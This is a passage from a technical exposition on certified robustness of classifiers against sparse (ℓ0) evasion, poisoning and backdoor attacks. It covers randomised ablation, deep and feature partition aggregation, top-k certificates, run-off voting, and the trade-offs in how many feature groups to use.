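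Levine and Feizi explained the difference by calculating how much information each kind of copy contains about the original image. Their example was an ImageNet-sized image with 150,528 channel values of 8 bits each, and they counted each value as a feature. If random replacement keeps each value with probability 10%, certifying one altered value requires 59.6% of the votes. Ablation with the same requirement can keep 14,521 values (9.6%), which contain 116,168 bits. A copy made by random replacement keeps slightly more genuine values on average but contains only 50,590 bits of information about the original, because the classifier can't tell which values are genuine.

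This calculation treats every possible image as equally likely. Real photographs are far more regular, so the exact ratio does not apply to them, but one of Levine and Feizi's experiments supports the explanation. They replaced the special symbol for hidden pixels with the average grey of the training images. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median radius from 8 to 7. On CIFAR-10, the median radius stayed at 7. The average grey is rare in the digits, so the network could still distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones. The encoding apparently matters little as long as hidden pixels remain recognisable.

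### The worst possible base classifier

Levine and Feizi proved that their certificates were valid, but not that they were as large as possible. Jia and colleagues settled that question by dividing the ablated copies into three regions.

- Region A contains the copies that only the original image can produce, because they show at least one attacked pixel with its original value.
- Region B contains the copies that only the altered image can produce, because they show at least one attacked pixel with its new value.
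- Region C contains the copies that both images can produce, because they hide all the attacked pixels.

A random copy of the original image falls in A with probability Δ and in C with probability 1 − Δ. A random copy of the altered image falls in B with probability Δ and otherwise in C. In the six-feature example, A and B contain five copies each and C contains ten.

The next step uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart, to identify the base classifier most vulnerable to the attack. Suppose we know only that the winning label has a share p of the original copies. Its share after the attack is smallest if as many of its votes as possible lie in region A, since the attack removes all of these copies. The rest lie in C and are unaffected, so the label is left with p − Δ. A rival label with an original share q ends with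 the largest share if all its original votes lie in C and it also receives every vote in B, which brings it to q + Δ.

The winner is therefore safe if p − q > 2Δ. Levine and Feizi's argument already implied this condition, but the new proof shows that the worst case can occur. For any attack that alters more pixels than the certified radius, Jia and colleagues construct a base classifier that is consistent with the measured bounds on the vote shares but makes the winning label lose or tie, so no analysis of those bounds alone can prove a larger radius. In 2023, Hammoudeh and Lowd called ablation with this certificate the state of the art among ℓ0 defences.

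### Certificates for the top k labels

Some systems return several labels, and we may only need the correct one to be among them. To push it out of the top k, an attacker must then give k other labels at least as many votes as the correct one, and the votes in region B have to be split among those k labels.

Take the k rivals with the largest vote shares, and let Sₜ be the sum of the t smallest shares among them. Jia and colleagues proved that a label with share p stays in the top k if

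p − Δ > min (Sₜ + Δ)/t, with the minimum taken over t = 1, …, k.

The attack can give any group of t rivals at most Δ extra votes in total, so the group ends with at most Sₜ + Δ votes, and its lowest-scoring member has at most the average, (Sₜ + Δ)/t. If the correct label keeps more votes than this for at least one choice of t, at least one of the k rivals has fewer votes than the correct label.

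Suppose the correct label "husky" has 30% of the votes and its three strongest rivals have 20%, 15% and 10%. Keeping husky in first place requires 30 − Δ > 20 + Δ, so Δ must be below 5%. For a place in the top three, the condition for t = 1 allows Δ up to 10%, t = 2 allows 11.7% and t = 3 allows 11.25%. The certificate can use the largest of these, 11.7%. With 1,000 visible pixels on ImageNet, husky would be certain to stay first if 2 pixels were altered and in the top three if 6 were.

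Jia and colleagues also applied the method to three-dimensional objects described by sets of points. With 16 points shown at a time, certified top-1 accuracy was 77.9% against 10 modified points and 57.0% against 50. Certified top-3 accuracy was 90.1% and 77.5%, respectively.

For k greater than 1, the certificate is almost tight, and the best provable radius may be one feature larger than the certified one. The exact worst case would divide the new votes evenly among several rivals, which isn't always possible with a whole number of copies.

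### What "tight" assumes

These results assume nothing about the base classifier beyond its vote shares. In the worst case, the classifier votes for the correct label on every copy that shows an attacked pixel with its original value, and for the rival label on every copy that shows one with its new value. One pixel out of 45 is unlikely to decide an ordinary network's vote so consistently. A certificate that used more information about the network could therefore be larger, even though the present one is tight.

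Lee and colleagues measured this kind of gap for their own method. Because their MNIST digits were black and white, they could try every possible change to one or two pixels. The certificate covered 92.1% of the test images against one altered pixel, while the exhaustive search showed that 95.4% were safe. Against two altered pixels, the certificate covered 77.4% and the search showed that 92.6% were safe, so some robust images were left uncertified.

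They found a larger gap with decision trees that classified molecules. Each tree used each feature at most once, so they could calculate the exact worst case. The worst-case probability from the general certificate differed from the exact one by an average of 0.36 for one altered feature and 0.40 for two. Neither experiment used ablation, so the gap for ablation may be different.

### Rounding, sample size and rival labels

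Each copy has one vote, so the true vote shares are always whole multiples of 1/C(d, e). Jia and colleagues use this to round the estimated bounds in the defender's favour. In the six-feature example, suppose sampling shows that cat has at least 81% of the 15 votes. That is 12.15 votes, so the true number must be at least 13. Rounding up to 13 certifies the prediction against one altered feature, which the 81% bound alone would not.

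Rounding has almost no effect at realistic sizes. With 45 of 784 pixels visible, it moves a bound by less than 10⁻⁷³, and it can enlarge the radius only if the estimate falls within that distance of the share required for another pixel. Jia and colleagues found negligible differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In examples small enough for rounding to matter, a computer can usually label every copy and compute the shares exactly instead of estimating them.

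Sample size matters more, although its effect also levels off quickly. The table gives the formula's radius for an ImageNet photograph with 1,000 visible pixels and α = 0.001, using only the winning class's share of the votes.

| Copies in the sample | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 80% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 17 |

Even a perfect measurement would give 34 and 17. One more altered pixel typically raises the required share by one or two percentage points here, and by about 3.5 points near the median radius on MNIST. Once the sampling error is well below that increase, more copies rarely change the result. For the same reason, the choice of α makes little difference in large samples.

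A separate bound on the rivals' votes can considerably increase the certified radius. Suppose a photograph's winning label has 60% of the votes and no other label has more than 10%. The simple certificate treats the remaining 40% as if they all belonged to one rival, so it requires Δ to be below 10%, which allows 5 altered pixels. If the certificate instead uses the 10% bound on each rival, Δ can be as large as 25%, and the radius rises to 14 pixels.

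The cost is that the bounds for all the labels must hold at once. Jia and colleagues divide α equally among them, so with 1,000 labels and α = 0.001 each bound may fail with probability only one in a million. This makes every bound slightly looser. The gain was still larger than the loss in their tests:

| Dataset and altered pixels | Certified accuracy, winner's share only | Certified accuracy, with rival bounds |
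|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | 70.4% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, 1 pixel | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, 5 pixels | 58.6% | 60.8% |

### Data that consist mostly of zeros

Some data are mostly zeros with a few ones. A graph, for example, can be stored as a table with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes. Flipping every entry with the same small probability ruins such data. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a citation network with 2,810 nodes and about 6 links per node. Flipping 1% of the entries would add about 28 random links to each node.

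Their sparsity-aware smoothing flips ones and zeros with different probabilities, so it can delete a large share of the ones while adding very few. It gives separate radii for entries an attacker deletes and entries an attacker adds. The table shows average certified radii for a network that classifies documents in a citation graph, when the attacker changes the words recorded for each document.

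| Method | Deleted ones | Added ones |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flipping, 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation, 20% of entries visible | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Flip 60% of ones and 1% of zeros | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Flip 80% of ones and 1% of zeros | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Flip 80% of ones and no zeros | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row is closely related to ablation. If the noise only deletes ones, a 1 that the attacker adds survives in 20% of the copies. The copies again fall into three regions, and Δ for r added ones is 1 − 0.8ʳ. This exceeds one half when r ≥ 4, so the simple certificate can cover at most three additions. Deletions are much easier to certify because the noise would have removed most of those ones anyway.

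Bojchevski and colleagues also made this type of certificate much faster to compute. Lee and colleagues' calculation sorted the noisy copies by changes across the whole input, which took about four days for each setting on ImageNet. But entries that the attacker doesn't change have the same effect on both probabilities and cancel out. Counting only the altered entries gave the same certified accuracy in 2.5 milliseconds, excluding the time to run the network on the samples.

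Bojchevski and colleagues describe ablation's guarantees as looser than their own. But Jia and colleagues prove that, when features are hidden at random, the vote shares alone cannot give a better top-1 certificate. The larger radii in the table therefore come from noise that suits sparse data, and ablation could not match them through a better proof that uses only the vote shares.

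## Feature partition aggregation: one vote per group of features

Ablation protects a trained model against altered test inputs, but its certificate does not cover altered training data. Feature partition aggregation covers both. It is based on an earlier defence against poisoned training data, but divides the table by columns instead of rows.

### Dividing the rows

The training data for a classifier form a table with one row per example and one column per feature, plus a column of labels. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the rows among many submodels and trains each submodel only on its own rows. The submodels then vote on the test input, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

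A hash function turns the contents of each row into a number, which determines the submodel that receives the row. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. With 50 submodels, they would divide this sum by 50 and use the remainder to pick the submodel. The result depends only on the row, so an attacker who inserts, deletes or reorders other rows cannot move it to a different submodel. Inserting or deleting one row therefore changes the training data of only one submodel, so it can change at most one vote. Altering a row can change two votes, because it is equivalent to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, which may go to a different submodel.

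On MNIST, Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 submodels on about 20 images of digits each. A typical submodel was right 49.5% of the time, but the ensemble was right 93.4% of the time, and its median certified robustness was 509 inserted or deleted training images. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, an ensemble of 50 submodels had an accuracy of 70.2% and a median certified robustness of 9.

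These certificates treat the test input as fixed. Every submodel uses the whole input, so altering a single pixel at test time could change all the votes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificates cover backdoors only on the assumption that the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

### Dividing the columns

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe feature partition aggregation as the transpose of deep partition aggregation. It works as follows.

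1. Divide the d features into T groups, with each feature in exactly one group.
2. Train one submodel per group. It receives that group's columns for every training row, along with all the labels.
3. Give each submodel its own columns of the test input and record the label it predicts.
4. Return the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, return whichever tied label comes first in a fixed order.

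Suppose a lender divides the 22 columns of its application table among 11 submodels, two to each. One submodel might predict repayment from income and occupation, and another from age and existing debt. If an applicant overstates their income, only the submodel that uses income can change its vote.

Each submodel always receives the same columns, so its inputs never have randomly hidden features. It can be any type of model, including decision trees, which often work well on tabular data. The certificate holds however the features are grouped, but the grouping affects the submodels' accuracy.

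### The certificate and its proof

Let the vote gap be the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, less one if a tie would go to the runner-up. Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that an attacker cannot change the prediction by altering r or fewer features, where

r = ⌊vote gap / 2⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down.

To see why, suppose an attacker alters r features. Each feature belongs to one group, so at most r groups contain an altered feature. The submodels for the other groups train on the same data as before and receive the same values from the test input, so their votes stay the same and at most r votes change. Each changed vote can take one vote from the winner and give one to a rival, so the winner's lead over any rival falls by at most 2r. Since 2r is no larger than the vote gap, the winner stays ahead of the runner-up or wins the tie. The gaps to the other labels are at least as large,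 so those labels can't overtake the winner either.

The table shows the worst case for 11 submodels that originally vote 7, 3 and 1.

| Altered features | Winner | Runner-up | Third label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 | Winner leads by 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | Winner leads by 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | Runner-up wins |

If ties favour the winner, the vote gap is 4 and the radius is 2. If ties favour the runner-up, the gap is 3 and the radius is 1. The attacker gains most by switching votes from the winner to the runner-up, because each switch reduces the lead by two. Switching the third label's only vote to the runner-up would reduce it by one.

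Even a unanimous vote among 11 submodels gives a radius of only 5. Certifying more altered features takes more submodels, which leaves fewer columns for each.

The formula is exact if altering any one feature lets the attacker choose its submodel's vote. In practice, a submodel that uses many features may not change its vote when one of them changes, so the smallest successful attack may need more features than the formula gives. An attack may also need more features if some of them lie in the same group, because together they can change only one vote. But the certificate has to cover an attacker who knows the groups and picks each feature from a different one.

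### Attacks on training data, test inputs or both

Hammoudeh and Lowd call their guarantee certified feature robustness. Let A be the set of features that the attacker alters in at least one training row, and B the set of features altered in the test input. A prediction has certified feature robustness r if a model retrained on the altered data gives the altered input the same label whenever A ∪ B contains at most r features. A feature in both sets counts only once, which Hammoudeh (2023) describes as "no double counting" in his doctoral thesis, *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*.

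| Attack on the lender's model | Altered in training | Altered in test input | Features counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | none | income | 1 |
| Poisoning | income | none | 1 |
| Backdoor | income | income | 1 |
| Poisoning one column and altering another later | income | age | 2 |

The proof assumes that the submodel with the income column may vote for any label, so the certificate is the same whether an attacker falsifies income in one row or in every row.

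Hammoudeh and Lowd motivate feature partition aggregation with a network of sensors, each of which supplies one feature. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training row and in the test input. Certificates that count poisoned rows typically cover changes to less than 1% of the rows, so they don't cover this attack. Under feature partition aggregation, the attacker has altered only one feature and can change at most one vote.

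The same problem can arise with vertically partitioned data, where several parties supply different columns about the same cases. For example, a lender might combine its own records with columns from an employer and a telephone company. If one of these suppliers is compromised, its columns may be wrong for every customer.

Counting altered columns is less suitable for an attacker who controls a few rows. Altering the top-left pixel in all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images counts as one feature, whereas altering one pixel in each of 20 images counts as 20 features if the positions all differ. Deep partition aggregation counts those 20 altered images as at most 40 insertions and deletions, but 50,000 altered images are far more than it can certify against.

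The certificate is also useful when the training data may already be poisoned, because the theorem applies to whatever data we start from. We can calculate the radius from the votes of the model we have. If the radius is 2 and the attacker altered at most two features, the original data would have produced the same label. That label may still be wrong, since the theorem guarantees only that the two predictions match.

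### A stronger guarantee can have a smaller radius

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe certified feature robustness as strictly stronger than the usual ℓ0 guarantee. With the same radius, it covers every evasion attack covered by an evasion-only certificate, as well as poisoning and backdoor attacks. It is also deterministic rather than probabilistic.

However, the two methods use different classifiers, so they can give different radii for the same image. Suppose ablation certifies an image against 10 altered pixels and feature partition aggregation certifies it against 4. Only the ablation certificate covers an attacker who alters 7 pixels of the test image, but it doesn't cover changes to the training data, which feature partition aggregation does within its limit of 4 pixels.

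Fixed groups can let an attacker influence more votes than ablation does. Dividing the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into 17 groups gives each submodel about 46 pixels, roughly as many as the 45-pixel copies used in ablation. An attacker who alters one pixel in each of 8 groups can influence 8 of the 17 votes, or 47%. With ablation, altering 8 pixels influences only 38% of the votes. The largest possible certified radius is therefore 8 pixels with 17 fixed groups, compared with 11 for ablation.

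This disadvantage shrinks when there are many more groups than altered items. Levine and Feizi compared fixed and random groups for an attack on 200 of 60,000 training labels, with 50 labels per submodel. The attack could reach 16.7% of the submodels with fixed groups and 15.4% with random ones.

In return, fixed groups make it practical to protect the training data. Ablation uses one base classifier trained on all the columns, so an altered training column could affect every vote. Training a separate model for each of thousands of random groups would take a lot of compute. With 17 fixed groups, we train 17 submodels and run each once to certify an image.

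### Earlier work on partitioned trees

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues had already trained decision trees on separate groups of features in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020). A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000. Their method is for problems with two labels, and the user must choose b, the maximum number of features the attacker may alter, before training. The method divides the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each. An attacker can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1, a majority, are unaffected. To improve accuracy, the method repeats this with new random groups and pools all the trees.

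The guarantee that most trees keep their original answers does not always protect the forest's prediction. Suppose b = 2 and the five trees vote 3 to 2 for "will repay". Altering one feature could switch one of the three votes and reverse the result, even though the other four trees are unaffected. Feature partition aggregation calculates the radius from the actual votes, so a vote of 5 to 0 has a radius of 2, 4 to 1 has a radius of 1, and 3 to 2 has a radius of 0.

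Calzavara and colleagues therefore check predictions separately. Their exhaustive check tries every relevant change to every set of b features, which quickly becomes too slow. A faster check counts a tree as wrong whenever the attacker alters a feature it used for that input, and estimates how many correct trees the attacker can affect by altering b features. Finding the worst set of features exactly is hard in general because the pooled trees use overlapping groups. Counting votes is enough when there is a single set of groups that don't overlap.

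Their guarantee covers only evasion, since they assume that training takes place in a safe environment. Using separate columns for each tree does not extend it to attacks on the training data, because the method discards a set of 2b + 1 trees if together they do no better than always predicting the most common label. An attacker who corrupts one training column could cause the method to discard a set it would otherwise have kept. The replacement would use new groups of columns, so one altered column could change every tree in the set.

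Calzavara and colleagues also note that, whatever the learning method, a model needs more than b informative features to stay accurate when an attacker can alter any b features at will. Dividing the features into groups therefore cannot protect a prediction that depends on a single feature.

### Keeping the submodels independent

The proof requires that a submodel whose columns the attacker leaves alone always casts the same vote. Ordinary training often violates this requirement.

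Neural networks start from random weights and are usually trained on the rows in random order, so retraining a submodel on the same data can change its vote even if no one has attacked its columns. Levine and Feizi, who divided the rows among submodels, made training repeatable by fixing each submodel's random seed and sorting its rows. When we divide the columns instead, sorting complete rows by their contents could let one altered column change the row order for every submodel. We can avoid this by keeping the original order or by sorting each submodel's data by its own columns and the labels.

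Preparing the data can also connect the submodels. In the table below, "unsafe" means that one altered row or column could affect several submodels.

| Preparation step | If submodels have separate rows | If submodels have separate columns |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract each column's average | Unsafe | Safe |
| Divide each row by its own total | Safe | Unsafe |
| Add a column that is the sum of two others | Safe | Unsafe unless all three are in one group |
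| Keep the 50 columns most closely related to the label | Unsafe | Unsafe |

For deep partition aggregation, Levine and Feizi had to correct existing code that calculated normalisation constants from the whole training set. Hammoudeh likewise avoided standardising columns in experiments that split the data by rows. When the data is split by columns, standardising is harmless as long as each column uses only its own average.

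A derived column can let one altered feature change two votes. Hammoudeh added the total floor area of a house by summing the areas of its first and second floors. This is safe when submodels have separate rows, but when they have separate columns, an attacker who alters the first-floor area also alters the total. If these two columns are in different groups, the votes of both groups can change.

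Selecting features for all the submodels together lets an attacker use a column in one group to affect another group's submodel. Making that column look more informative can push a column from the other group off the list of selected features. Selecting features separately within each group avoids the problem.

For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd blank out the pixels outside a submodel's group before randomly shifting and flipping the training images. Shifting the images first could move another group's pixels into positions that the submodel uses. Similarly, if every submodel starts from a network pre-trained on all the columns, one altered column can affect every submodel. Pre-training on other data is safe if the attacker can't alter those data and each submodel still uses only its own columns.

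Finally, the theorem assumes the groups are fixed. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest choosing the groups by testing different options on validation data held out from training, and they allow some values in these data to be altered. But if an attacker can alter the data enough to change the choice of groups, every submodel may change, and the theorem does not cover that attack.

### One source with several columns

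A compromised source may supply more than one feature. Suppose a weather station records temperature, humidity and air pressure, and each of these features is in a different group. An attacker who controls the station can change three votes. If the vote counts are 7, 3 and 1, the certified radius is at most 2, so the certificate does not cover this attack.

Putting all three columns in one group solves the problem, because together they can then change only one vote. The radius is a limit on the number of altered groups, so a radius of 2 covers an attacker who alters any number of features in any two groups. If each source's columns are all in one group, the radius also holds for the number of compromised sources. But there can't then be more groups than sources, so with five sources the radius can't exceed 2.

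Categorical features raise a similar issue. In experiments with separate rows, Hammoudeh gave each category its own column of zeros and ones. Changing a house's neighbourhood then alters two columns, because the old neighbourhood's goes from 1 to 0 and the new one's from 0 to 1. If these columns are in different groups, changing one original feature can use up two units of the radius. Dividing the original features into groups before encoding the categories is safer.

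### Altered training labels

The basic certificate assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels. Every submodel trains on all the labels, so in the worst case a single false label could change every vote.

Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the application. An attacker who controls one sensor in a factory may have no access to the maintenance records that show which machines failed. But if the task is to predict a sensor's next reading, an attacker who falsifies that sensor's readings also falsifies the labels. In the BadNets attack on street signs, the altered training images also had false labels, so the basic certificate doesn't cover the attack, no matter how small the trigger is.

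Hammoudeh and Lowd propose two extensions. One divides the rows as well as the columns, so that each label is used by only one submodel. The formula for the radius stays the same, but the radius now limits the total number of altered features and labels. A radius of 2 covers two features, two labels, or one of each. However, each submodel trains on much less data. With 11 submodels, each would receive about one eleventh of the columns and one eleventh of the rows, which is less than 1% of the table.

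Hammoudeh and Lowd define the assignment of rows to submodels as a function of each row's features and label. If the function uses values that the attacker can alter, changing one column could move rows between many submodels, and the proof would fail. Assigning rows by a fixed row number that the attacker can't change avoids this.

The other extension divides only the labels. Each submodel receives its own columns for every row, but labels for only its share of the rows. It uses semi-supervised learning, treating the remaining rows as unlabelled examples from which it can still learn which values tend to occur together. The formula for the radius is again the same.

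Levine and Feizi tested a similar idea against attackers who alter only labels. With 50 submodels on CIFAR-10, letting each submodel learn from all the images without their labels raised the ensemble's accuracy from 70.2% to 90.9%. The median certificate covered 25 altered labels. The gain may be smaller when each submodel sees only some of the pixels. Because Levine and Feizi trusted the images, they could also share one learned representation among all the submodels. If an attacker can alter features, each submodel has to learn from its own group of features alone.

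Both extensions count every false label separately. A backdoor that alters the same pixel in 100 training images and mislabels all of them counts as 101 changes, one for the pixel and 100 for the labels. These certificates are therefore better suited to a few false labels than to many.

### Certificates for the top k labels

Hammoudeh and Lowd also certify that a label remains among the k labels with the most votes. A simple algorithm finds the radius, which has no short formula. At each step, the algorithm moves one vote from the protected label to the label in place k + 1. It stops when the protected label drops out of the top k, and the radius is one less than the number of votes moved.

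Take the votes of 7, 3 and 1 again, and suppose we want the winner to stay in the top two.

| Votes moved | Protected label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The label drops out after four changes, so the radius is 3, however ties are broken. For first place, it was 2 at best.

If the protected label has no votes left but stays in the top k because of the tie rule, the algorithm takes votes from the leading label instead. Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that the resulting radius is exact when each altered feature can switch one vote to any label. The algorithm uses only the vote counts, so it also works for deep partition aggregation and for both extensions to altered labels.

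## How the votes are counted and how the features are divided

The certificate for feature partition aggregation depends only on the winning label's lead over the runner-up. Submodels that vote for a third label add nothing to this lead, even if nearly all of them rank the winner above the runner-up. A second round of voting between the top two labels can take these rankings into account. Some ways of dividing the features also give much better submodels than others.

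### A second round between the top two labels

A classifier usually computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores to hold a second round of voting. It was designed for ensembles that divide the training rows, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted it to ensembles that divide the features.

In the first round, each submodel votes for its highest-scoring label, and the two labels with the most votes advance. In the second round, each submodel votes for whichever of these two it scores higher, and the label with more votes wins. The method changes only how the votes are counted, so it works with submodels that are already trained. Each submodel compares two of its own scores, so it doesn't matter if one submodel's scores are generally higher than another's.

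Altering one feature can change all of one submodel's scores but none of the others', so it can change at most one vote in each round.

A second round of voting doesn't help when there are only two labels, because both advance and every submodel votes as it did in the first. It doesn't help when the submodels predict numbers either. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) how to certify the median of an odd number of predictions. The median is below a limit exactly when most of the predictions are, so each submodel in effect casts a two-way vote.

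### Two ways to attack a run-off

G(a, b) is the first-round vote gap between labels a and b. H(a, b) is the gap in a direct contest, where every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Both gaps are one smaller if ties go to b. The winner of the run-off is w, and the other finalist is u.

An attacker can make another label a overtake w in the second round. If a is not yet a finalist, it must first displace u, and it must then beat w. One altered feature reduces each of these gaps by at most two. Label a therefore can't displace u until the attacker has altered more than ⌊G(u, a)/2⌋ features, and can't beat w until the attacker has altered more than ⌊H(w, a)/2⌋. The attack needs both, so it fails up to the larger of these numbers. Since the attacker can choose the most convenient label, w is safe from overtaking against

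r₁ = min over a ≠ w of max(⌊G(u, a)/2⌋, ⌊H(w, a)/2⌋)

altered features. If a is u itself, G(u, u) is 0 and only the direct contest matters.

The attacker can also eject w in the first round by lifting two labels, a and b, above it. Label w goes through as long as G(w, a) or G(w, b) is at least zero. Switching a vote from w to a lowers G(w, a) by two and G(w, b) by one, and switching it to b does the reverse. The best mix of switches isn't obvious in advance. Let D(i, j) be the number of altered features that w can withstand when the two gaps are i and j. Then

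D(i, j) = 1 + min{D(i − 2, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 2)}.

The recursion stops when both gaps are at most 1. D is then 0, except that D(1, 1) = 1. A single switch can make both gaps negative when they are 1 and 0, but when both are 1 it leaves one of them at 0, so w still goes through.

The limit r₂ is the smallest value of D(G(w, a), G(w, b)) over all pairs of other labels, and the certified radius is the smaller of r₁ and r₂. With ten labels there are 36 pairs. A computer can tabulate D once and reuse the table for every input.

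### Nine submodels and three labels

Suppose nine submodels choose among labels 0, 1 and 2, and ties go to the lower number.

| Submodels | First choice | Choice between 0 and 1 | Choice between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the first round, labels 0, 1 and 2 receive 4, 3 and 2 votes, respectively. Under plurality voting, label 0 has a vote gap of 1 and a radius of 0, because switching one vote from label 0 to label 1 would make label 1 the winner.

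With a run-off, labels 0 and 1 go through and label 0 wins by 6 to 3. The calculation of the radius has three parts:

- Label 1 is already a finalist and trails by 3 in the direct contest, so label 0 can withstand one altered feature.
- Label 2 trails label 1 by 1 in the first round and label 0 by 5 in the direct contest. The larger limit is ⌊5/2⌋, so label 0 can withstand two.
- The first-round gaps between label 0 and the others are 1 and 2. One switch turns them into −1 and 1 or into 0 and 0, and D is 0 in both cases, so D(1, 2) = 1.

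The radius is therefore 1. Altering two features can push label 0 out of the top two by switching one of its votes to label 1 and another to label 2, which makes the counts 2, 4 and 3.

The preferences of label 1's three voters matter even though their label loses. Suppose they preferred label 2 to label 0. Label 0 would still win the original run-off against label 1 by 6 to 3, but it would lose to label 2 by 5 to 4. An attacker could then switch one vote from label 1 to label 2, making the first-round counts 4, 2 and 3 for labels 0, 1 and 2. Label 2 would reach the run-off and win, so the radius would be 0. Rezaei and colleagues point out that this attack is counter-intuitive because it takes votes away from the runner-up.

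### When a run-off helps

A run-off can also reduce the radius. Suppose nine submodels cast 5, 2 and 2 votes for labels 0, 1 and 2, and both voters for label 2 prefer label 1 to label 0. Under plurality voting, label 0 leads by 3 votes and has a radius of 1. In the run-off, label 0 wins by only 5 to 4, so its radius is 0.

The formula for overtaking can slightly understate the true radius. Suppose 15 submodels cast 8, 5 and 2 votes for labels 0, 1 and 2. All five voters for label 1 prefer 2 to 0, and both voters for label 2 prefer 0 to 1. Label 2 needs two switched votes to reach the final and one to win it, so the formula gives a radius of 1. But label 2 can reach the final with two switches only if both votes come from label 1, and those submodels already prefer 2 to 0, so switching them gains label 2 no votes in the final. The attacker needs a third switch to win, so the true radius is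 2.

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, run-off voting raised certified accuracy for almost every number of groups and altered pixels. The largest gains were 12.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. With 60 groups on MNIST, certified accuracy against 12 altered pixels rose from 39.1% to 50.5%.

Accuracy on unaltered digits can also rise, because the right label sometimes comes second in the first round and wins the second. With 130 groups, it rose from 57.5% to 69.9%. Rezaei and colleagues, who divided training rows, found slightly lower accuracy on unaltered data. They attribute this to submodels voting between two labels when they ranked neither first. Their gains were largest against attackers who could alter many rows. They left elections with more than two rounds for future work, because the certificates would be harder to calculate and the lower-ranked scores may be less reliable.

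A run-off cannot raise the largest possible radius, which still depends on the number of groups.

### How many groups

Suppose a share p of the T submodels vote for the right label and a share q vote for the most common wrong label. The vote gap is then T(p − q), and the certified radius is about half of that. Dividing the features into more groups increases T, but each submodel then uses fewer features, so p usually falls.

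For example, if ties favour the winner, 20 submodels with p = 80% and q = 10% have a gap of 14 votes and a radius of 7. With 40 submodels, p = 60% and q = 20% give a radius of 8. With 80 submodels, p = 40% and q = 25% give a radius of 6. Doubling the number of groups increases the radius only if p − q falls by less than half.

The table shows this trade-off in Hammoudeh and Lowd's CIFAR-10 results with plurality voting. A single model trained on all the pixels had an accuracy of 95.4%.

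| Groups T | Pixels per group | Largest possible radius | Accuracy | Certified, 13 pixels | Certified, 26 pixels | Certified, 52 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 2 | 91.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 41 | 12 | 78.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 55 | 19 | 27 | 70.4% | 44.1% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 115 | 9 | 57 | 62.4% | 47.7% | 33.5% | 7.0% |
| 250 | 4 | 125 | 53.3% | 44.0% | 35.6% | 21.5% |
| 500 | 2 | 250 | 43.8% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 24.7% |
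| 1,024 | 1 | 512 | 33.0% | 29.7% | 27.0% | 21.7% |

The best number of groups rises with the size of the attack, from 115 for attacks on 13 pixels to 250 for 26 and 500 for 52. No single classifier achieves all three best results, so the defender has to decide in advance which attacks matter most. Even when each submodel uses only one pixel, the ensemble labels 33% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

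Tables with fewer columns allow fewer groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested Weather, a dataset with 128 feature columns, where a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature. Of the group counts they tried, 5 groups gave the highest certified accuracy against one altered column (77.4%), 21 groups against four altered columns (50.0%), and 45 groups against six (38.8%).

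The same trade-off exists when the groups contain training rows. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compared 50 and 250 groups of CIFAR-10 images. With 250 groups instead of 50, the average accuracy of a submodel fell from 56.2% to 35.2%, and the ensemble's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 55.8%. Certified accuracy against 10 inserted or deleted images was slightly higher with 50 groups, at 46.4% compared with 44.3%. Against 20 such changes, it was 19.4% with 50 groups and 34.0% with 250.

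### Features that are useful only together

Some features are informative only in combination, and a submodel can use them together only if they are all in the same group. With 22 columns split into 11 groups of two, only 11 of the 231 possible pairs share a group.

In the extreme case, the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two columns. Suppose columns a and b are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" exactly when they differ. A submodel that sees both columns is always right, but one that sees only a can do no better than guess, because the label is "yes" half the time whether a is 0 or 1.

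If a and b are the only informative columns, separating them reduces accuracy but not certified robustness. Changing a alone always changes the correct label, so a classifier that is correct on every input cannot be robust to a change in even one feature.

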